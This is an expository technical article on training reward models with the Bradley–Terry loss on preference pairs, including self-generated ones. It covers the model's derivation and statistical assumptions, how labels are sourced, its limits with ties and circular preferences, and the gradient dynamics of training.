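# Training a reward judge with the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs the model generates itself

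## The loss, the judge and the pairs: basic ideas

A reward judge, or reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers use the scores to train a second model, the policy, which writes the responses. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response.

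Developers usually train the judge on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt, one labeled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). The standard training objective is the Bradley–Terry loss, which shrinks as the judge's score for the chosen response rises above its score for the rejected one. For years people labeled the pairs. In more recent methods, the models in training write the responses, and often a model or a fixed procedure supplies the labels too.

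### Why open-ended tasks need a judge

For some tasks, a program can check the model's answer. It can compare the answer to an arithmetic problem with the known result, or run code against tests, and pass the outcome to the training algorithm as a reward. Nobody can write such a program for a poem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert (2026) presents two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. A reader may prefer one, but there is no answer key. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) call such tasks unverifiable because human preference defines quality, so a judge has to replace the program.

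Reinforcement learning needs far too many scores for people to score every response themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which used simulated robots and Atari games, where a system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They fitted a reward model to a small set of human judgements and trained the policy on the model's output, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which the researchers had no obvious reward formula.

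A trained judge can be used in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to the same prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy.

### Comparing and scoring

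A score out of 100 carries more information than a choice between two responses, and anyone who has scores for both can work out which is better. Asking people only for the choice can therefore seem wasteful. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this argument with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 people for each task. Some participants entered a number for each item, while others saw the same items in pairs and picked the one with the larger value. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups.

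Direct comparison produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, 17% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of those derived from numbers. Comparing was also faster, and the median participant finished the same task in 84 seconds instead of 305. People apparently do not compare two things by scoring each and checking which score is higher. They also calibrate their scores differently, so one person's seven may be another's five. Comparison had a much smaller advantage for advertising taglines, the task closest to judging prose. That task had no true answers, so the researchers counted disagreements between participants, and found 29% for comparisons and 31% for scores.

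Christiano and colleagues reported the same difficulty with scores, as their raters found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. They also tested whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from scores, using the true rewards in place of human answers. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

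Ratings are sometimes a better choice than comparisons. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, point out that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating can be cheaper and easier to give, and that a few of them quickly show roughly how good an item is. Comparing the two worst candidates in a pool gives almost no information about which are the best. They therefore use ratings early to find the good candidates and comparisons later to rank them. The theoretical results of Shah and colleagues are consistent with this approach, since a comparison yields only one bit and has to be accurate enough to make up for that.

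AI raters, like human ones, seem to score inconsistently. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), a scale built from five AI models' pairwise comparisons agreed with human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct AI scores did. Pooling the five models explains at most two points of this gain, because the two models tested individually, also using comparisons, came within two points of the pool.

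### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Learning from comparisons requires a rule that connects scores with choices. The Bradley–Terry model is such a rule. It gives every item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that i wins a comparison with j at

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

An item three times as strong as its opponent wins three comparisons in four. Strengths have to be positive, which is inconvenient for a neural network whose output can be any number, so it is common to write each strength as the exponential of a score, p_i = e^(r_i). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) then gives the second form:

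P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to one half, large positive numbers to nearly one, and large negative numbers to nearly zero. The Bradley–Terry model holds only under certain conditions, which real preferences may not meet.

The judge gives response y to prompt x a score J(x, y). In each pair, y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ is the rejected one. The margin is J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the recorded preference, based on the judge's scores, is σ(margin).

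The loss follows from maximum likelihood, the principle of picking the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If the pairs are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the σ(margin) terms, one for each pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum. Reversing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum, which is what training software looks for. Each pair then contributes

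loss = −log σ(J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻)),

and training lowers the average of this quantity over the dataset. Some papers write log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is the same thing. Lambert stresses that the logarithm has to come before the averaging, because maximising the average probability is a different objective. The difference is largest for pairs that the judge gets badly wrong. A recorded preference to which the judge gives a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the total loss, whereas in an average of plain probabilities no pair can cost more than 1.

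Suppose the judge scores the chosen response 2 and the rejected one 1. The margin is 1, so the judge gives the recorded preference a probability of σ(1) ≈ 0.73, or 73%. The loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31, using the natural logarithm. The first form of the model gives the same probability, with strengths e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73. If the label were reversed, the margin would be −1, the probability 27% and the loss 1.31. Two equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69.

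Training with the Bradley–Terry loss is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with a difference of scores as its input. The outcome is always "yes" because the rejected response's score is always subtracted from the chosen one's. For example, the judge's last step may be linear, J(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b, where h(x, y) is the list of numbers by which the network represents the text, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The constant cancels in the subtraction, so the margin is w·(h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)), a weighted sum of the differences between the two representations.

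Anything else that the two scores have in common drops out as well. If c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt, then

(J(x, y⁺) + c(x)) − (J(x, y⁻) + c(x)) = J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻).

Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% and the same loss of 0.31 as scores of 2 and 1. Because of this property, called shift invariance, preference pairs do not determine the overall level of the scores. This has no effect on best-of-N sampling, which compares only responses to the same prompt. But a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another do not by themselves show that the first response is better, and a high score does not show that a response is good. Goldberger and Rudi observe that ratings contain information about the average quality of a pool and comparisons contain none, so a judge could rank ten bad answers perfectly with nothing in its scores to show that all ten are bad. Since the level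 is arbitrary, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to an average of zero before training the policy on them.

The loss depends on the spread of the scores but not on their level. Doubling scores of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the implied probability that the higher-scored response is preferred from 73% to 88%.

### How developers build the judge

Most judges start out as ordinary language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, at each one. To make a judge, developers add a scalar head, a small linear layer that converts one hidden state into a single number. In the usual design, as Lambert describes it, the head reads the hidden state at the last token, often a special marker for the end of the text. It uses the last token because each hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens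 before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole prompt and response.

During training, the judge scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, each with the prompt, and the software computes the loss from the first score minus the second. Training can update both the head and the language model beneath it. Developers commonly go through the data only once because further passes tend to make the judge fit those pairs too closely. After training, the judge scores one response at a time, without needing a pair. Generative judges, which write out a verdict in words, work differently.

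### From chess tournaments to chatbots

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952, and the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959. Chess players' Elo ratings use a closely related method. Zermelo also gave a procedure for calculating players' strengths, which was long the standard tool although it can be slow, according to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). His procedure finds one number for each player, whereas a judge calculates a score from a response's text and can therefore score responses that have never been compared. Researchers in reinforcement learning began using human rankings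 around 2011, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues combined the Bradley–Terry loss with deep neural networks. From 2019 AI laboratories applied the approach to language models, first for tasks such as summarising and then for following instructions in general. It became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Soon afterwards Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that replaced some of the human labels with those of a language model, which picked the better of two responses according to a written principle.

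### Three questions about a pair

The terms "human", "synthetic", "self-generated" and "on-policy" are easy to misread when applied to preference data, because they describe different aspects of it. It helps to ask separately who or what wrote the responses, who or what labelled them, and which model is trained on the pair.

A preference pair is "self-generated" if its responses came from the models in the training loop, regardless of where the label came from. The pairs used in 2017 already met this definition, because the policy produced the video clips that people chose between. "On-policy" is a narrower term for responses that came from the current version of the policy that the judge will score. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data often use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from the same family of models.

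The label can come from a person who reads both responses or from a separate AI model that does the same, as in Constitutional AI. It can also come from the judge being trained, in which case the pair is called self-labelled. To make such a pair, the developers sample several responses, score them with the judge, and mark the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

Two further sources of labels require no opinion about the finished texts. The first is an answer check, in which a program tests each response against a known solution and labels a correct response as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. The second is construction, in which the way the developers produce the two responses fixes their order in advance. Lambert gives the example of a request for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developers send a model the request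 once with the condition about the letter and once without it, then file both poems under the full request, with the first as chosen. Chu and colleagues also build their pairs by procedures that should make one response better than the other. Such labels can be wrong, because a model can ignore the condition about the letter g, and unless somebody checks, its poem will still be labelled as chosen.

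As for the third question, the Bradley–Terry loss updates the judge, and the policy changes only later, when it trains on the judge's scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead uses the pairs to train the policy directly, without a separate judge. The answers to these questions can be combined freely, as in Olmo 3, an open language model released in 2025. Its developers took the chosen responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B, and trained the policy on the pairs. These pairs were labelled by construction, but they were not self-generated and were not used to train a judge.

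### Why developers want self-generated pairs

The most obvious reason to avoid human labels is their price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a preference from an AI model costs less than a cent. A contract with a data company at the smaller end of the market costs around $500,000 and may run for six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard part of the early batches. For a pair labelled by construction, the only expense is the computing time needed to generate the responses.

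Human preference data also goes out of date, because the pairs cover the kinds of response that some policy was writing when people labelled them, and training then changes the policy. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited the gap. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies repeated the same moves endlessly. The remedy was to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changed. This is difficult with human labellers, whose time developers may have to book weeks ahead, but easy when the training loop can generate and label a new batch after every update.

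The same experiment supports the third reason, that a judge should learn from responses like those it will have to score. For language models the evidence is less settled. Lambert cites research in which on-policy pairs worked better for RLHF than popular datasets assembled from many models, but adds that the need for them is not well documented. The recipe behind Olmo 3 is based on the opposite view, that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. But that recipe trains a policy directly, whereas a judge has to rank whatever the current policy writes, so unfamiliar responses are a bigger problem for it.

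None of these reasons concerns label accuracy, the share of pairs in which the response marked chosen is actually better. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and synthetic preference data as consistent but high in bias. Bias is more dangerous for a judge because random errors partly cancel out over many pairs, while consistent errors all push the judge in the same direction. The loss does not protect against bias because its only inputs are the two scores and the label. If the label is wrong, the loss trains the judge to score the worse response higher.

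## What the Bradley–Terry model assumes about preferences

σ(margin) can be read as the probability of a preference only if the labelling is random in a particular way. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) worked out what kind of randomness this requires in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, because the best-known papers on reward models had adopted the formula without explaining what it implies about the people who label the pairs.

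### From annotators to a probability

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a utility r(x, y), a fixed number that measures how good the response is. The judge's score estimates this number.

Annotators perceive the utility with a bias. Annotator A's bias, b(x, y, A), can be positive for one response and negative for another, and A picks the response with the higher sum of utility and bias. A would therefore always give the same answer to the same pair. The choice is random because the developers draw an annotator at random from a large population whose members have different biases.

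The remaining assumption is about the shape of those differences. For any pair, the bias for one response minus the bias for the other follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. Annotator A prefers y₁ to y₂ when

r(x, y₁) + b(x, y₁, A) > r(x, y₂) + b(x, y₂, A),

or, after rearranging, when the difference in bias b(x, y₂, A) − b(x, y₁, A) is smaller than r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). A standard logistic variable falls below a number t with probability σ(t), so

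P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

On this account σ(margin) is a share of people. A margin of 1 means that 73% of annotators would choose the higher-scored response.

Three responses have three pairwise differences in bias, one of which must equal the sum of the other two, but the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. Sun and colleagues resolve this by giving each response its own bias, drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random values. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables of equal scale is exactly logistic, so all three differences are logistic and one still equals the sum of the other two. Independence is a strong assumption for real annotators, though, because someone who likes long answers has a positive bias towards all of them.

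In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model that used Gaussian variation, the ordinary bell curve, instead of Gumbel. The probability is then Φ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve. Sun and colleagues say the logistic version is popular because it fits data better and its mathematics is easier. The two curves differ mainly at the extremes. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, each 80% of the time, then D beats A about once in 65 comparisons in the Bradley–Terry model and about once in 173 in Thurstone's. A label that puts D above A, perhaps by mistake, adds 4.2 to the Bradley–Terry loss and would add 5.2 to a loss built on Thurstone's curve, so the logistic version penalizes gross labelling errors a little less.

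### Transitivity and circular preferences

Each response has one score, so preferences in the model are transitive. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. The model also fixes how strongly A must be preferred to C. The odds that one response beats another are e raised to the difference in their scores, so the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, both have odds of 4 to 1, so A must beat C with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time. If people choose A over C only 85% of the time, no set of scores can match all three rates.

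Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an exact test for whether scores can reproduce a set of preference rates. The test adds the log odds of the comparisons around a closed loop, reversing the sign when a step goes from loser to winner. Such scores exist if and only if every loop sums to zero. In the example, log 4 + log 4 − log 16 = 0.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent circular preferences. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The log odds are 0.85 at every step and add up to 2.54, but the model requires them to add up to zero. Since the three responses are in identical positions, the best fit gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, which is no better than chance. A model free to predict 70% would reach 0.611, and more data cannot close this gap.

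Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each labeller's preferences are consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses the Condorcet paradox from voting theory to show that three labellers are enough. If one ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and the last C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

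The Bradley–Terry fit can also get the ranking wrong when the preferences are not circular. In an example from Xing, A is better than B, B is better than C, and the majority is right about every pair. The majorities are 60% for A over B, 60% for A over C and 88% for B over C. If each pair is compared equally often, the fit ranks items by their total wins. B has the most wins because it beats C so often, and the fitted scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C.

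Xing attributes such uneven majorities to attention. Some flaws are obvious, while others take effort to find, and annotators have limited time. An even split between two responses can mean they are equally good, or that one is much worse in a way few people noticed. The Bradley–Terry model treats the responses as equally good in both cases.

In one set of real votes, preferences departed only slightly from the Bradley–Terry model. Xing analysed 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. About 4.2% of the variation in log odds was circular, meaning that no scores could represent it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and exceed 3.5% only one time in twenty, so we can reject the model at the 5% level. But the best scores lose only 0.0034 bits per comparison, roughly a thirty-fifth of the loss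 in the 70% circle, and part of that is noise. The votes pool many users and prompts and compare whole chatbots, so they don't show how circular preferences are among responses to a single prompt.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduces the General Preference Model, which replaces the single score with a list of numbers for each response. It computes a preference from the two lists together, and swapping the responses reverses the preference's sign. The model can represent circular preferences, and it predicted deliberately circular ones better than a Bradley–Terry judge did. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates the transitive part of a preference from the circular part.

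Makhijani and Ugander (2018) proved in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that no parametric model capable of circular preferences has a concave log-likelihood, which would guarantee that fitting does not get stuck at a merely local optimum. This hardly matters for a deep neural network, whose log-likelihood is not concave in its parameters anyway. A more practical problem is that a pairwise model does not give each response its own score, which best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning normally use.

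### Similar responses and ties

Luce derived the model from an axiom called independence from irrelevant alternatives, which states that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. In the model, those odds depend only on the two responses' scores, so how similar the responses are makes no difference.

The resemblance between two texts can strongly affect how consistently readers prefer one to the other. Suppose readers split evenly between two poems, A and B, and someone corrects a spelling mistake in A to produce A′. When readers see A and A′ side by side, nearly all of them, say 99%, will pick A′. But the correction sways few readers when they compare A′ with B, so A′ still wins about half the time. The Bradley–Terry model cannot fit all three rates. A 99% preference for A′ over A requires a score margin of 4.6, and since A and B have equal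 scores, A′ would also have to beat B 99% of the time.

The model also has no place for ties, because the two probabilities add up to one. In the Arena data that Xing used, 31% of votes were ties. Developers can discard them, or count each as half a win for both sides, an approach that *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes as straightforward before turning to models with a tie probability of their own. Two such models date from 1967 and 1970, and *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) sets out their formulas. Rao and Kupper added a threshold θ, at least 1, below which annotators cannot tell the items apart:

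P(i beats j) = σ(margin − log θ), P(i beats j or ties) = σ(margin + log θ).

Davidson instead gave ties their own weight. With scores s_i and s_j, the weights of the three outcomes are e^(s_i) for a win by i, e^(s_j) for a win by j, and ν·e^((s_i + s_j)/2) for a tie, where ν sets how common ties are. Both models reduce to Bradley–Terry when θ = 1 or ν = 0, which removes ties. In both, ties become more likely as the scores get closer.

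*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that only Davidson's version preserves Luce's axiom. With a margin of 1, his odds of a win against a loss are always e to 1, or 2.7 to 1, the same as without ties. In Rao and Kupper's model with θ = 2, they are 3.7 to 1. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applied a model that allows ties to reward learning, and Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Lightning*, used one to train a judge of generated video. Such a model could also be used for pairs labelled by an answer check, since two correct solutions tie under the check.

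Another extension uses ordinal labels, such as "good", "normal" and "bad". The judge in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The probability that the chosen response wins is the probability that a rating drawn for it exceeds one drawn for the rejected response. If the ratings were continuous and followed Gumbel distributions of fixed shape, this would be the Bradley–Terry model. Labels can anchor the scale because training pushes the probability for a "good" response into the upper part of the range, which gives a score some meaning by itself. Adding these labels hardly changed accuracy on pairs. A judge with 32 billion parameters went from 74.2% to 73.9% on average over four benchmarks. Accuracy on pairs does not depend on the level of the scores, so this result is not evidence against anchoring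 them.

### Regression instead of a league table

A sports league estimates a separate score for each team from many matches, and Chatbot Arena does the same for chatbots. Sun and colleagues cite a version with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 for each model. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Reward judges are trained on far fewer, because each response usually appears in only one pair, so N responses come with about N/2 comparisons. The pairs are like separate two-team leagues that have each played one match, with no matches between teams in different leagues.

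The judge can still learn because it calculates scores from features of the text, so every comparison helps estimate the same parameters. If responses that answer the question directly win in many pairs, the judge raises its scores for direct answers in general. Springall used the same idea in 1973, writing each competitor's strength as a weighted sum of measured characteristics, which lets an analyst rate a new team before its first match.

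Sun and colleagues prove that such a regression eventually recovers the true differences in reward. Their theorem is about a feedforward neural network that receives an embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents the prompt and response. It has several conditions:

- The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a reward that is a smooth function of the embedding.
- Comparisons with a nearly certain outcome are rare.
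- The network has a suitable size, with most of its weights at zero.
- Training gets close to the lowest possible loss.

As the number of pairs grows, the judge's probabilities then approach the true probabilities, and its margins approach the true differences in reward over most of the embedding space.

The condition about nearly certain outcomes arises because the logistic curve is almost flat at its ends. A small error in a probability p becomes an error in the margin about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. This factor is 4 at 50% and 101 at 99%. Sun and colleagues conclude that developers should compare responses that are fairly close in reward. Pairing a very good response with a very bad one gives more accurate labels but less information about the size of the gap.

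The theorem guarantees that training succeeds with enough pairs, but it guarantees little at practical sample sizes. Its error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−k/(k + d)), where n is the number of pairs, d is the length of the embedding and k grows with the smoothness of the reward. With k = 4 and an embedding of 1,000 numbers, halving the bound would take about 10^75 times as many pairs. Judges trained on tens of thousands of pairs work because real rewards depend on the embedding in much simpler ways than the theorem allows for.

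The choice of comparisons in the data also matters. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure called connectivity, which is high when the training pairs cover the kinds of difference that the judge will be used to assess. They trained linear judges on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on the same responses. A judge trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset that emphasises safety, reached 74% accuracy, while one trained on SHP reached 78% with smaller margins but almost five times the connectivity. The best judge, at 82%, was trained on the dataset that also supplied the test responses.

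### Whether the right ranking is enough

A correct ranking is enough for a developer to pick the best of 500 responses, without knowing what share of people would prefer it to the runner-up. Sun and colleagues call this weaker condition order consistency, which requires the judge to give a higher score to whichever of two responses has the higher true reward. Any judge whose score is a strictly increasing function of the true reward meets this condition, even if every probability it implies is wrong.

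True rewards are not observable, so in practice the judge can only learn to agree with the labels. The researchers prove that a judge that agrees closely with sufficiently accurate labels also agrees with the true order. But a guarantee of just under 96% requires the annotators to be right at least 99.5% of the time on nearly all pairs, and the judge to match practically every label.

Best-of-N sampling requires only order consistency, but reinforcement learning maximises an average, so the spacing of the scores can also matter. If one policy always earns a true reward of 2, and another earns 0 half the time and 3 the other half, the first has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. A judge that returns e raised to the true reward ranks every response correctly, but it gives the policies averages of 7.4 and 10.5 and so favours the second. If training could move the policy anywhere, it would settle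 on the best response to each prompt under either scale. However, developers usually keep the policy close to its starting point, and then the spacing affects the result.

If the judge only needs to rank responses, the Bradley–Terry loss is one of several options. Sun and colleagues propose a classifier that ignores which responses were paired. It learns to predict whether a single response was chosen ("wins") or rejected ("loses"), and the log odds of "wins" serve as the score. The classifier in effect estimates how often a response would beat a random opponent, and it can be trained with any standard classification software.

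### Twelve thousand simulated comparisons

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. They used the open models Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning, and prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Each model wrote ten responses to every training prompt. An existing "golden" reward model labelled the pairs in place of annotators. It labelled a pair correctly with probability σ(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between its scores for the two responses and β represents the annotator's skill. Six values of β gave error rates from 38% down to 5%.

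The judges were small neural networks on top of fixed embeddings. For the classifier, the researchers also tried LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees. Each judge then picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and the golden model scored the picks.

The classifiers did better overall than the Bradley–Terry judges, with the largest difference on noisy labels. When β was 1, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs. The Bradley–Terry judges did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

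This pattern is surprising because the simulated annotators fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Their formula, σ(β × gap), is that model with all utilities multiplied by β. The Bradley–Terry loss can therefore do worse than the classifier even when its assumptions hold, probably because the classifier works better with limited, noisy data. The experiment did not test annotators with circular preferences or a shared bias. For pairs labelled by a reliable procedure, the relevant result is the one at low error rates, which favours Bradley–Terry.

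The researchers also tested pairs of responses to two different prompts, which both the loss and the theorem allow. Such responses tend to differ more in reward, and under the assumed noise, larger gaps mean fewer wrong labels. Judges trained on these cross-prompt pairs did better than judges trained on same-prompt pairs. The benefit was greatest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality, a condition in which same-prompt pairs often produced a useless judge. The benefit disappeared when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst. Two responses sampled at random from one model were about as close in reward as those in the similar-quality condition, so the problem is likely to be common in practice.

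People may not be able to label cross-prompt pairs as well as the golden model did. An annotator has no obvious basis for deciding whether a poem about a goldfish is better than a solution to an equation. The golden model can always subtract one score from the other, but if it was trained only on same-prompt pairs, the loss did not constrain how its scores compare across prompts.

### Labels without an annotator

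All of this assumes a person, or a simulated one, who might have chosen differently, but many self-generated pairs are labeled without one. For example, a program might mark a response as chosen if an earlier judge scored it above some threshold and as rejected if it scored below. Running the program again on the same two texts gives the same label. The preference rate for every pair is then 0% or 100%. No finite margin produces either rate, so the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, as Cheng and colleagues observed with pairs that rank real videos above generated ones. How wide the margins get depends on how long the developers train and which settings they use, so a σ(margin) of 0.95 from such a judge doesn't mean that 95% of people would agree.

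Labels by construction can involve chance of another kind. Pukdee and colleagues consider pairs in which a "good" generator writes the chosen response and a "bad" generator independently writes the rejected one. Let p₊(y) and p₋(y) be the probabilities that the two generators write y in answer to a given prompt. Two texts y and y′ can enter the dataset with y as chosen, which happens with probability p₊(y)·p₋(y′), or the other way round, with probability p₊(y′)·p₋(y). The share of cases with y as chosen is

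p₊(y)p₋(y′) / (p₊(y)p₋(y′) + p₊(y′)p₋(y)) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r(y) = log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)).

This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, but it involves no annotators, utilities or Gumbel biases, and the score measures how much more likely the good generator is to write the text than the bad one. Suppose the good generator opens 60% of its responses with a direct answer, the bad one does so in 20%, and they are otherwise identical. Among pairs with one direct and one indirect opening, the direct response is the chosen one 86% of the time. A well-fitted judge will therefore predict 86%, whether 55% or 99% of readers prefer direct openings.

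The judge still ranks texts correctly if the features that distinguish the good generator's texts are also the ones that make a text better. If the good generator's texts differ only in having more exclamation marks, the judge will score texts with more exclamation marks higher. In either case, the judge's probabilities will match actual preference rates (calibration) only by coincidence.

The derivation also assumes that the two responses are independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may not hold when the chosen response was made by editing the rejected one. The corrected poem A′ and its original form such a pair. When no scores can reproduce the true preference rates, training moves towards the Bradley–Terry model whose probabilities are closest to them, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. In a simulation,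 the researchers distorted a set of preference rates so that no scores could reproduce them, using a distortion chosen to leave the closest scores unchanged. With 131,072 pairs, judges recovered those scores about as well as they did from undistorted data, but their predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, against 2.8 for the undistorted data. Other distortions can also change the order of the scores, as the example with majorities of 60%, 60% and 88% shows.

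### The loss without the theory

Many practitioners would accept these objections and keep the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the model a local approximation to a complex feedback process, "useful because it gives a simple loss". Feng, He and colleagues note in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2026) that researchers who train ranking systems use the same formula as a pairwise logistic loss, often without mentioning Bradley and Terry. Taken this way, the formula is a smooth penalty for ranking two responses in the wrong order, and it needs no more justification than the loss of any other classifier. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives this position some theoretical support by deriving guarantees for the logistic loss that hold even when no Bradley–Terry model fits the data, although they weaken as the misfit grows.

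The defence is sound for a judge that only picks the best of several responses, provided its training pairs are not badly circular or lopsided. It does not extend to methods that use σ(margin) as a probability. For example, a developer who discards every pair in which the higher-scoring response has a probability below 90% is assuming the judge is calibrated, and would first have to check its probabilities against people's actual choices.

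## What one training step does to the judge's scores

A judge's margins result from many small training steps. At each step, the software computes the gradient of the loss, a list of how fast the loss changes with each of the judge's parameters. It then moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, controls the length of the move.

### Deriving the gradient

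Write m for the margin, J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻). The loss on one pair is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its derivative with respect to m is

−e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m)) = −1 / (1 + e^m) = −σ(−m).

The parameters affect the loss only through the margin, so the chain rule gives

gradient of the loss = −σ(−m) · (∇J(x, y⁺) − ∇J(x, y⁻)),

where ∇J is the gradient of a single score. A training step goes against the gradient, so it adds η·σ(−m)·(∇J(x, y⁺) − ∇J(x, y⁻)) to the parameters.

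The factor σ(−m) is the push on the pair. It equals the probability that the judge gives to the opposite of the recorded label.

| Margin | Probability given to the label | Push | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A small step on one pair changes its margin m by about η·σ(−m) times the squared length of ∇J(x, y⁺) − ∇J(x, y⁻). The margin therefore widens unless the two gradients are equal, but the chosen response's own score can still fall. Suppose we train only the judge's last linear layer, whose input is (1, 1) for the chosen response and (2, 1) for the rejected one, and η·σ(−m) is 0.1. The step adds (−0.1, 0) to the weights, which lowers the chosen score by 0.1 and the rejected score by 0.2.

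Once the judge ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, further training on that pair has little effect. In the table, the push at a margin of 4 is about a twenty-eighth of the push at zero. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) shows that this can happen early under DPO, whose loss has the same form but uses implicit scores computed from the policy's own probabilities. After 14% of one pass through the data, a model with 8 billion parameters ranked 98.5% of the validation pairs correctly. The other 86% of the pass added 0.7 percentage points. A fifth of the way through, the implicit scores were near 95 for chosen responses and −76 for rejected ones, a gap at which the push is practically zero. Most of the rejected responses had no reasoning block, so the model could recognise them by their format without assessing the answer.

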